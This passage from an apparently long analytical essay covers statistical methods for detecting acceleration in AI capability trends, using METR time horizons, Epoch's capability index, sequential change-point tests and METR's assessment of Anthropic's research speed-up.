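The timing also counts against this explanation of METR's trend, because the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, already depended on the longer tasks. The join could help explain why the trend since 2023 is steeper than the full series, but not why horizons grew faster in 2024 than in 2023.

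The main reply to Lewis is that two measures built in different ways both show an acceleration. The ECI doesn't use human working times, and METR's horizon doesn't depend on the changing mix of public benchmarks, so an error from either source can't explain both accelerations. Epoch AI also found a speed-up on its mathematics index. But all three results could still have a common cause, such as the measures' emphasis on work that computers can check. One reader told Lewis that the ECI and the horizon express the same thing in different units. If so, their agreement supports the common trend but doesn't show that each unit represents the same gain in ability.

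Lewis notes that WeirdML V2, the only measure on which Epoch found no acceleration, is a single benchmark with low discrimination. That fits his explanation, but WeirdML V2's history is too short to show whether he is right.

### METR's plot with more flexible models

Nguyen and Fithian tested another assumption behind METR's trend, that a task's difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They compared METR's logistic model, which uses one slope for all AI systems, with two alternatives. The first relates difficulty to human time with a flexible curve. The second also gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for similarities within task families and for repeated attempts that tend to succeed or fail together. Both alternatives predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's model on all 12 accuracy measures, although many of the differences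 were small compared with their uncertainty.

The alternative models hardly affected the horizons of the strongest systems, so the recent part of the trend depends little on this assumption. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. None of their models uses release dates, so the trend appears only when they plot the estimates against time.

They also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. They chose the units that best matched METR's values, so the agreement doesn't test the overall growth rate. But rescaling couldn't have created or removed a bend. The shape of METR's trend therefore doesn't come from assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty.

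This result doesn't resolve the issue Lewis raised, because the ability estimates come from the same tasks and the model gives every task the same discrimination. It also doesn't show how the scale will behave above 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the difficulty of new tasks could rise unusually slowly or quickly with their length, and that checks on a straight-line model wouldn't detect this.

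### Refitting the trend

When a measure changes, the safest comparison uses the same models and the same tasks throughout. By METR's counts, 102 tasks carried over from TH1 to TH1.1 unchanged. An analyst could use METR's public data to recalculate every horizon on those tasks and refit the trend. The smaller set contains fewer long tasks, so this check works better for models up to 2025 than for the newest ones.

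A second fit should leave out the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. Without Opus 4.5, the doubling time of the five-model line since 2024 falls from 90 days to 81, and without GPT-5 as well it falls to 76. Errors near the ceiling therefore didn't cause the fast growth in this series. The oldest model's horizon should be checked too. Replacing GPT-4o's five minutes with its earlier TH1 value of 9.2 minutes lengthens the doubling time to 106 days, a larger change than cutting the last two horizons by 35% produces.

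Both versions of the measure are worth fitting in full, with the same start dates and the same test for a break. If only one version shows a break, the revision may have caused it. If both do, as with METR's faster growth since 2024, the difference between their slope ratios shows how much the size of the break depends on the tasks.

For the ECI, an analyst could refit the index separately with benchmarks from before and after the start of 2024. Lewis didn't try this because discarding data adds noise, which could hide a real change. If the bend disappears in a refit, repeating the fit on random sets with the same number of benchmarks would show whether the cause is the benchmarks' age or their smaller number.

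## Detecting an acceleration while it is happening

The tests described so far assume a finished series. Someone trying to detect an acceleration as it happens has a series that gains a point every month or two, and must decide after each new point whether to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches real changes earlier but produces more false alarms from chance variation.

### Testing after every release

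A single test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. An analyst who repeats the test after every release and stops at the first significant result has many chances to get one. In 1969, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated that, for a simple test of an average, the false positive rate is 8% after two tests, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. The rate keeps rising with more tests, so anyone who tests for long enough will eventually find an acceleration in a series that has none.

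The scores of record-setting models on the ECI might have given an early sign of acceleration. A line fitted to the first five, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predicts a score of 129.2 for 12 September 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini came out that day and scored 136.6. Chow's forecast test gives a p-value of 0.017 for this gap, so one release would have been enough to reject the old trend. Leaving out GPT-4 raises the forecast to 132.6, still four points below o1-mini's score.

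The alarm is less convincing after allowing for repeated testing. The forecast test needs at least three earlier models, so an analyst who ran it at every opportunity would already have tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Multiplying the p-value by three to correct for the three tests gives 0.05. One release also could not show whether the growth rate had changed or the level had jumped. And no one could have run this test at the time, because it uses scores from a later index.

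### Simulated accelerations

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues tested how quickly an acceleration could be detected. They simulated successive AI models whose capability rose steadily until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and faster after it. The difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. One simulation covered ten years, with 600 models and 30 benchmarks. Each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the team kept only scores within a range such as 5% to 95%.

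The detection method used only these benchmark scores to estimate each model's capability. It then focused on the frontier models and fitted two straight lines to their capabilities over time, searching for the date where the slope changed. It flagged an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when all the models accelerated. Noise affected the delay most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

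The effect of noise agrees with the formula for the standard error of a slope. When models are released at a steady rate, the standard error is proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to the window length raised to the power 1.5. With eight times as much noise, the window must therefore be four times as long (8^(2/3) = 4) for the same standard error.

The same formula predicts that large accelerations should be much easier to detect. Quadrupling the slope changes it three times as much as doubling it, which should cut the delay roughly in half. But the simulations found little difference between accelerations of two, four and eight times, which Ho and colleagues called surprising. One possible reason is that at 60 models a year, only 10 to 15 appear in the first two or three months, and few of those set records.

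The speed came with many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and they want other evidence before an alarm is treated as conclusive.

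Using a simple threshold helps explain both results. Suppose the alarm goes off at a slope ratio of 2. If the true ratio is also 2, even a nearly perfect estimate will fall below the threshold about half the time. Early estimates vary much more, so one of them may pass the threshold quickly. But this noise can also push an estimate past the threshold when nothing has changed.

The simulations also make detection easier by keeping nearly all the artificial models close to one of two trend lines, so each new model provides evidence about the frontier. Most real models are well below the frontier, and the ECI gained only 13 record-setting models in the 21 months from September 2024. The paper's appendix lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times, not the factors in the main text, and doesn't break down the false positives.

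Ho and colleagues also ran the method on real scores and found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just under their threshold of 2, so the method raised no alarm. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024. Epoch's later analysis of the ECI also put the break in April 2024, with a ratio of 1.85.

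Ratios of 1.95 and 2.05 would provide almost the same evidence, but only the second would have raised an alarm. The run also used data from more than a year after the break, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the method detects a break. To measure the delay, an analyst would have to repeat the fit at the end of each month, using only the scores available by then.

### What an alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm is right depends on the test's false positive rate, its power, and the prior chance of a real acceleration, before anyone looks at the data. Suppose the test has 90% power and the prior chance is 20%. Both values are assumed rather than taken from the simulations.

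Out of 100 cases, 20 then have a real acceleration, and the test detects 18 of them. The other 80 have none, but a false positive rate of 38% produces about 30 alarms. Only 18 of the 48 alarms are right, or 37%. The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates:

| False positive rate | Chance of a real change after an alarm | Chance of a real change without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
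| 5% | 82% | 3% |
| 14% | 62% | 3% |
| 38% | 37% | 4% |
| 54% | 29% | 5% |

Under these assumptions, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. At a false positive rate of 38%, an alarm raises the probability of a real acceleration from 20% to 37%, while no alarm lowers it to 4%. The 4% figure depends heavily on the assumed power of the test. If the test detected only half of real accelerations, the probability without an alarm would be 17%.

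A second alarm from an independent measure with the same error rates would raise the probability that the acceleration is real from 37% to 58%. Running the same test again a month later adds much less, because the second fit reuses nearly all the data. The ECI and METR's time horizons aren't fully independent either.

### Alarms that allow for repeated testing

Ho and colleagues described their detection method as ad hoc and suggested borrowing better ones from *sequential testing*, the branch of statistics for data that arrive over time. A sequential method sets its threshold for the whole period of monitoring rather than for a single test.

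The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is the simplest. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. To use it here, an analyst fits a line to a stable period and forecasts each new score. Let z be the forecast error divided by the usual scatter. After each release, the analyst updates a running total:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold h. The allowance k, often 0.5, keeps small errors from accumulating. Scores above the forecast push S up, while scores near or below it bring S back towards zero. Several moderately good models in a row can therefore set off the alarm.

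The threshold h determines the average time between false alarms. With k = 0.5 and independent, normally distributed errors, h = 2 gives a false alarm about every 39 releases, and h = 4 gives one about every 340. At seven records a year, close to the recent pace for the ECI, those intervals are about five and a half years and 48 years.

Page's method eventually gives a false alarm if monitoring continues forever. Chia-Shang James Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proposed tests in 1996 that limit the chance of ever giving one. An analyst starts with m observations from a stable period, then adds up the forecast errors that follow, refitting the line before each forecast and scaling the errors so that they have equal variance. With s for the scatter and n for the number of observations so far, including the first m, one version raises an alarm when the size of this sum exceeds

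s · √(n · (7.78 + ln(n / m)))

The threshold rises as the series grows, just fast enough to keep the total chance of a false alarm near 5% however long the monitoring lasts. The theory assumes that m is large, so the 5% is only approximate with a dozen AI models.

The next table compares the delays for an ECI-like series that had been rising by 14 points a year. The series has a scatter of 1.16 points, seven records a year and 13 records from before the change. The table shows how many records would be needed to raise an alarm if every new score fell exactly on the new line and the analyst knew the old line exactly.

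| New rate (points a year) | CUSUM, h = 2 | CUSUM, h = 4 | Chu, Stinchcombe and White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 | 4 records (7 months) | 5 records (9 months) | 8 records (14 months) |
| 21 | 3 records (5 months) | 4 records (7 months) | 5 records (9 months) |
| 28 | 2 records (3 months) | 2 records (3 months) | 4 records (7 months) |

Stricter control of false alarms delays detection by a few months to half a year here. The added delay is limited because scores move further from the old line with every release after the slope changes. Real delays would vary, and those in the last column would be longer in practice because each refit absorbs part of the change. That test also takes longer to detect changes that occur later, since its threshold keeps rising.

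A CUSUM chart can be misleading if the estimate of the old slope is wrong. The 13 ECI records since September 2024 give a slope with a 95% margin of error of 1.4 points a year. If the fitted slope is one point a year too low, the forecast errors will keep growing even if the growth rate never changes, and the chart with h = 4 will raise a false alarm after about 12 records. Runs of good models also cause false alarms, because the thresholds for both methods assume independent errors.

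### Has global warming sped up?

Climate scientists face the same problem with a much longer data series. After the record temperatures of 2023, many asked whether global warming had accelerated. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (2024), Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues examined four global temperature records going back to 1850, using statistical models that allowed a warm or cold year to affect the next.

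The team found no change in the warming rate after the 1970s in most of the records. In one series, the best fit showed warming of 0.019°C a year from 1970 to 2012 and 0.029°C a year afterwards. This 53% rise wasn't statistically significant once the test allowed for the search over dates and the correlation between years. The team calculated that the rate would have had to rise by at least 55% for a surge to be detectable at that point.

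This is more useful than reporting only "no significant change", because it shows how large an acceleration the test could have missed. The data couldn't rule out a rise of a third, which would matter a great deal for the climate.

Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf reached a different conclusion in a 2025 preprint, *Global Warming has Accelerated Significantly*. They first estimated and removed the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output. With less noise in the series, the faster warming after 2015 became statistically significant. The two findings are compatible, since natural variation can hide an acceleration in the raw series that shows up after adjustment. The second finding depends on how well the adjustment works.

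An acceleration should be easier to detect in AI progress than in global warming, because the trend is larger relative to the noise. The ECI rises in a year by about 12 times its usual scatter, while the planet warms in a year by only about a fifth of the scatter in annual temperatures, which is roughly 0.1°C. By the standard error formula, detecting a doubling of the warming rate should take about 30 times as long as detecting a doubling of the ECI's rate of increase, or years instead of months. But the noise in AI progress is harder to account for. Climate scientists know a lot about what causes their noise and can measure El Niño separately, while no one has a comparable record of what makes one AI model better than the trend and the next one worse.

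### Trends that analysts revised along the way

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which makes the slope 1.7 times as steep. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that newer models then exceeded even the faster trend.

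A revision like this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the strong models that prompt it are also used to fit the new trend. Later models provide a better test, since AISI estimated the 4.7-month trend without them. But after six months, the faster trend is only 1.4 times as high as the slower one, and the gap takes almost a year to reach a factor of two. A few models well above both lines could mean a still steeper slope or a one-off jump.

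Changes to the index can also create a false alarm. Globaia puts the ECI frontier at 174 in November 2026, set by Claude Fable 5.2. The line through the 13 earlier records predicts about 168 for that month, so the new record seems to be about six points above the trend. But the same page puts GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in Epoch AI's September table. Epoch re-estimates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by several points. An analyst should refit the old trend with the new edition's scores before concluding anything from the gap.

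A total can grow at an accelerating rate even when none of its parts does. Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, and an annualised 8 in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing by three to four times a year and Anthropic by ten, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased. Suppose one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5 times a year, while the other grows tenfold each year. Total revenue then grows by factors of 4.2, 5.1 and 6.6 over the next three years, although neither company has accelerated. Progress at the frontier of AI capability can accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving developer takes the lead.

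### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling of the pace of AI progress that lasts and is due to AI. A steeper slope alone is therefore not enough. Anthropic also has to work out how much of the change came from AI doing research.

Staff estimates of their own productivity don't directly show whether AI progress is accelerating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making researchers' work four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, users of its best internal model put their own speed-up at around 12 times. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the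 same factor.

Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, instead use the slope ratio on AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 fitted a line through eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 came out later but was only 1.0 point above the line.

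The slope ratio leaves out Opus 4.7 because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so didn't set a record. This is consistent with Anthropic's method, but it removes evidence that the general pace hadn't changed. But Opus 4.7 may belong to a smaller and cheaper class of model than Mythos, in which case its score is weak evidence about the frontier. The sensible response in the spring was to wait for more models, because one point above the line could have come from a larger training run, and the next record would show whether the gap was growing.

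METR has twice questioned how Anthropic judged its own position. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's criticisms included the size and wording of a staff survey.

The second disagreement was over the August report, in which Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

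No indicator of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so an estimated factor of 1.97 doesn't show that the company is below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

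### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its own assessment on 5 November 2026. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

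METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The best-documented evidence is the AECI trend, which Globaia reports as 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterwards.

The result depends on which models and methods go into it:

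| Data or method | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| With newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from other developers | 1.4 |

The range of estimates from other methods extends much closer to no acceleration than the 95% interval does. Neither range is narrow enough to show whether Anthropic has reached a factor of 2. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%, not counting the added uncertainty from the choice of method.

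More data will help slowly. If the standard error is inversely proportional to the window's length to the power 1.5, another year at the same rate would narrow the interval to about 1.7 to 2.1. This estimate is optimistic because part of the uncertainty comes from the earlier slope, which new models don't help measure. Two years of data might still not show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

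According to Globaia's summary, METR has two explanations for the lower ratio of 1.4 when all developers are included. Anthropic may have been behind the frontier in 2025 and later caught up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth about AI progress in general. Or other developers may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make their early scores too high and 1.4 too low. Which explanation is right matters because, at an earlier rate of 15 points a year, a ratio of 1.4 means 6 extra points a year and a ratio of 1.9 means 13.5.

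The Indian Express reports that METR described three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Information about these models is valuable for detecting an acceleration as it happens, because outsiders normally learn about such models only months later.

But unreleased models need to be dated the same way as the rest of the series. Suppose a developer improves steadily by 15 points a year and always releases a model three months after finishing it. If the analyst uses release dates for the public models and completion dates for the unreleased ones, the scores will appear to jump by 3.75 points where the type of date changes. The earlier period also needs to include unreleased models, because a developer probably had strong ones then too, and leaving them out would affect the comparison.

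Attributing the acceleration to AI adds more uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the overall pace of progress doubled and AI contributed 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI alone made progress 2^0.8, or 1.7, times as fast. The AI Futures Project got the same figure, according to Globaia. With that share, overall progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast for AI alone to have doubled the pace.

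METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless judged, from the assessment and Anthropic's policy, that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. The disagreement is partly about whether the threshold means a doubling of total progress or a doubling due to AI. The central estimates satisfy only the first definition.

Outsiders can't repeat most of this analysis. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised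 a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands relative to its safety policy.

METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration in the next 12 months, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The index also can't yet show whether Anthropic's growth rate is still rising. Globaia cites an argument that the data fit a one-time jump as well as they fit a feedback loop in which better models speed up research on their successors. If the jump came from one larger training run, the underlying speed-up might be only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

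## Making and judging a claim of acceleration

A growth rate is easier to trust if it has predicted scores that came after it was fitted. Several published rates are now old enough to check this way. The calculations below are new and use scores from METR and Epoch AI.

### Earlier claims on later data

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. As Sevilla and colleagues (2022) note, that trend came from only 15 systems, and the first and last almost determine it. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, from 2012. That is 18.2 doublings in about 61 months, or one every 3.4 months. If AlphaGo Zero had used a tenth as much, the same calculation would give a doubling time of 4.1 months.

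Using data up to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that training compute doubled every 5.7 months. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute for frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year, or doubled every five to six months. Over four years, compute grows almost 18,000-fold at OpenAI's 2018 rate but only about 340-fold at the 5.7-month rate. A forecast that extended the 2018 trend for four years would have been about 50 times too high, even though compute kept growing very fast.

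The fitted line contained no information about budgets, but within two months Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used costs to argue that such growth would soon become unaffordable. For example, if the price of computing halves every two years, compute growth of 11.5 times a year makes the largest experiment about eight times as expensive each year. At that rate, a $10 million experiment would become a $5 billion one in three years.

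Kwa and colleagues tentatively remarked in 2025 that horizons had doubled about every three months in 2024, and that remark did better. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and extends both the three-month doubling time and the paper's 207-day trend to later models. TH1 and TH1.1 are METR's older and newer task suites.

| Model | Suite | Forecast, 207 days | Forecast, three months | Measured |
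|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 1.6 hours | 3.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1 | 2.3 hours | 7.2 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 2.3 hours | 7.5 hours | 4.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 1.7 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 2.5 hours | 8.0 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 3.2 hours | 14 hours | 12 hours |

Every model exceeded the slower forecast. The three-month forecast was too high for all three models on TH1 but close for two of them on TH1.1. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an on-trend improvement, and the interval for its horizon, 75 to 350 minutes, excludes the three-month forecast. The result for Opus 4.6 depends on which estimate is used, since the lower one, 5 hours 20 minutes, would put it nearer the slower forecast. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 115 days on TH1 and every 113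 on TH1.1. Kwa and colleagues were therefore right that growth had sped up, but a three-month doubling time was probably somewhat too short.

A line fitted to the four ECI records from September 2024 to April 2025 predicts a score of 164.5 on the day Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, while a line fitted to all seven records up to October 2025 predicts 160.1. The actual score was 162.5, so the first forecast was 2 points too high and the second was 2.4 points too low. Both forecasts used scores from the September 2026 edition of the index, so they test how well a straight line extrapolates but don't show what an analyst could have predicted in 2025.

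Epoch AI used its latest trend, with data from 1 September 2026, to predict a score of 165.3 for a record-setting model on 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch later scored it at 167, within that interval. Adding Astra to the fit raises the slope since September 2024 only from 14.2 to about 14.5 points a year.

This success is weak evidence that the trend continued unchanged. Claude Fable 5 already held the record at 162.5, so no new record could have fallen below the interval. Growth since June could also have been more than two and a half times the old rate without pushing the score above the upper limit. A forecast only 12 weeks past the last record can rule out a large jump, but it is a poor test for a change in slope.

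Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November, which is at the upper edge of Epoch's interval for that month. The score comes from a newer edition of the index, so it can't yet count as a hit or a miss.

Forecasts of acceleration can also be too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times.

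### How to make the claim

1. Write down the series, the rule for the window and the rival shapes before the next scores arrive. One such rule would be to use every ECI record from the last three years and compare a straight line with a bend, a jump and a curve. An analyst who has already seen the old scores can treat this rule as independent only for models that come later.

2. Report the rate for every reasonable start date, and say which one the headline figure uses.

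3. Give the slope ratio with an interval that repeats the search for the break date in each resample. The two periods must not overlap. METR's rate since 2024 is 2.2 times its full-series rate, but the full series includes the same recent models, so this is not a before-and-after ratio.

4. Refit without the newest models. The last six ECI records up to Claude Fable 5 rise by 17.4 points a year. Without the newest one the slope is 18.9, and without the newest two it is 16.3.

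5. Repeat the analysis on a series built in a different way. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that Claude Mythos looked dramatic on METR's chart but was not far off trend on the ECI. METR's *Featured Research* describes a comparison of nine benchmarks in fields such as science, mathematics, robotics and self-driving. They generally improved at rates similar to METR's original seven-month doubling time, so the three-month rate for software tasks may not apply elsewhere.

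6. State a result that would refute the claim, and the date by which it would do so.

For the last step, suppose the ECI record on 1 December 2026 is 174, and someone claims that the frontier is now rising by 28 points a year instead of 14. By 1 June 2027 the record would be about 188 at the faster rate and 181 at the slower one. The claimant could agree to withdraw the claim if the record is below 184.5 then. The two predictions differ by seven points, about six times the usual scatter, so a slightly lucky starting score would not decide the result.

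The terms should also specify that the existing record counts if no new model comes out, and that both scores must come from the same edition of the index. A claim of smaller acceleration takes longer to test. If the claim were 17 points a year instead of 14, the two forecasts would be only three points apart after a year.

### Rewriting a weak claim

The common summary of METR's figure of 88.6 days, "Progress now doubles every three months", goes beyond what the data support in almost every word.

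"Progress" can refer to many things, from exam scores to scientific discoveries. METR measured the length of software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, so anyone who claims acceleration from METR's data should specify that measure.

"Now" suggests the current rate, but the January estimate averages over models released in 2024 and 2025. The newest model with a January horizon discussed here is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The present tense of "doubles" also turns a past average into a forecast, so the accurate wording is "doubled, on average".

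"Every three months" leaves out other defensible answers, which depend on the start date and the task suite. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and therefore follow a slightly different trend, so neither suite gives the single correct rate (METR, 2026).

The claim also needs a margin of error. The line through five models from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 90 days, with a 95% Student-t interval of 68 to 134 days that accounts only for the models' scatter around the line.

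A supportable version would be:

From 2024 to November 2025, the length of software tasks that the best AI models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every 89 days on METR's newer tasks. The scatter of five models suggests a range of roughly 68 to 134 days. Starting the trend in 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, and using METR's older tasks with the 2024 start gives 109 days. The 89-day doubling time is shorter than the average since 2019, about 196 days, but METR's tasks may not represent other kinds of work.

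A claim of acceleration still needs a forecast. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the time horizon would reach 16 hours in mid-April 2026 if it doubled every 88.6 days, in mid-June if it doubled every 131 days, and at the start of October if it doubled every 196 days. An analyst could have published all three dates in January 2026.

METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours that spring, which favours the fastest rate. But METR's estimates become unreliable at 16 hours, so this series could not be used to test a forecast for the following year.

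### Questions for a reader

Someone judging another person's claim usually can't rerun the analysis, but can still ask:

- Faster than what? The METR report, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, compares Anthropic's past year with its progress from October 2023 to October 2025. The report's main estimate uses a baseline that starts in March 2024.
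- Is the quantity a growth rate, or only a bigger gain than last year's?
- How many new records came after the supposed change, and how many developers do they come from?
- Did the analyst choose the break date, or the way of grouping the models, after seeing the scores?
- Did the tasks, scoring rules or index edition change during the period? If so, does the same break appear in a version that stayed fixed?
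- Would a one-off jump fit as well as a steeper slope?
- Does a higher score mean more useful work? METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI-written software fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.
- Who controlled the evidence? OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could redact METR's report on its research.
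- What result would change the claimant's mind, and how did the same person's earlier forecasts turn out?

### When the claim is that nothing changed

A claim of constant progress needs evidence too, and a non-significant test on a few models provides very little.

Of the 13 ECI records from September 2024 to June 2026, the first seven, up to October 2025, rise by 12.7 points a year, and the last six by 17.4. The difference of 4.7 points a year has a standard error of 2.6 and a p-value of about 0.10, even if the analyst chose the dividing date in advance. This is weak evidence of acceleration, but it could easily be reported as "no evidence".

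But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.1 to 10.5 points a year, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight slowdown to a speed-up of about 80%. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up, the true rate would have to rise from 12.7 to nearly 21 points a year.

To support a claim that the rate of progress hasn't changed, the analyst should decide beforehand how large a change would matter and then show that the interval excludes changes that large. Suppose that changes of less than 2.8 points a year, a fifth of the usual rate, don't matter. The interval now extends 5.8 points on either side of the estimate, so it would include changes that matter even if the estimated difference were zero. If new records kept arriving at the same rate, the later period would have to grow from seven months to about 17 before the interval could be narrow enough to exclude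 them.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

A change in a trend can show that progress sped up, but not why. To say that AI caused the speedup, an analyst has to estimate how fast progress would have been if researchers had used AI less.

Growth in other inputs is the first alternative explanation to rule out. METR ruled out training compute at Anthropic, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be right, because companies also spend on staff, data and smaller experiments. Naam adds that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from the company catching up with the frontier. Marcus attributes a lot of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters, which developers can add without AI doing any of the research.

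The size of AI's effect also depends on which acceleration the analyst is explaining. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, which means that AI alone made progress there about 1.7 times as fast. If the same share held for all developers, whose slope ratio is 1.4, the factor would be only 1.3.

A claim that AI caused a speed-up can also be checked against the timing. Anthropic's faster trend began in late 2025, when METR thinks other causes mattered a lot, so the claim that AI caused the initial speed-up is weaker than the claim that AI was sustaining it a year later.

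Evidence on researchers' output is more direct, but it is hard to convert into an estimate of progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this increase implies, under standard economic assumptions, that AI coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output. For example, if output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives twice the output. Others at METR disagree with the argument, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

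Survey data are easier to collect but less reliable. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The workers estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier research on the gap between perceived and actual gains.

That earlier research was an experiment in early 2025, in which METR found that open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. METR (2026) later estimated that developers who returned for a second study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers the estimate was 4% less, and that interval also included zero. METR considers a real speed-up likely by late 2025, and warned that the gains could be much larger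 among the developers and tasks missing from the study.

An experiment like this can establish cause because it assigns AI use at random, so other differences between the groups should balance out. But it measures hours spent on individual software tasks, while the claim about AI progress concerns the capability of a company's next model.

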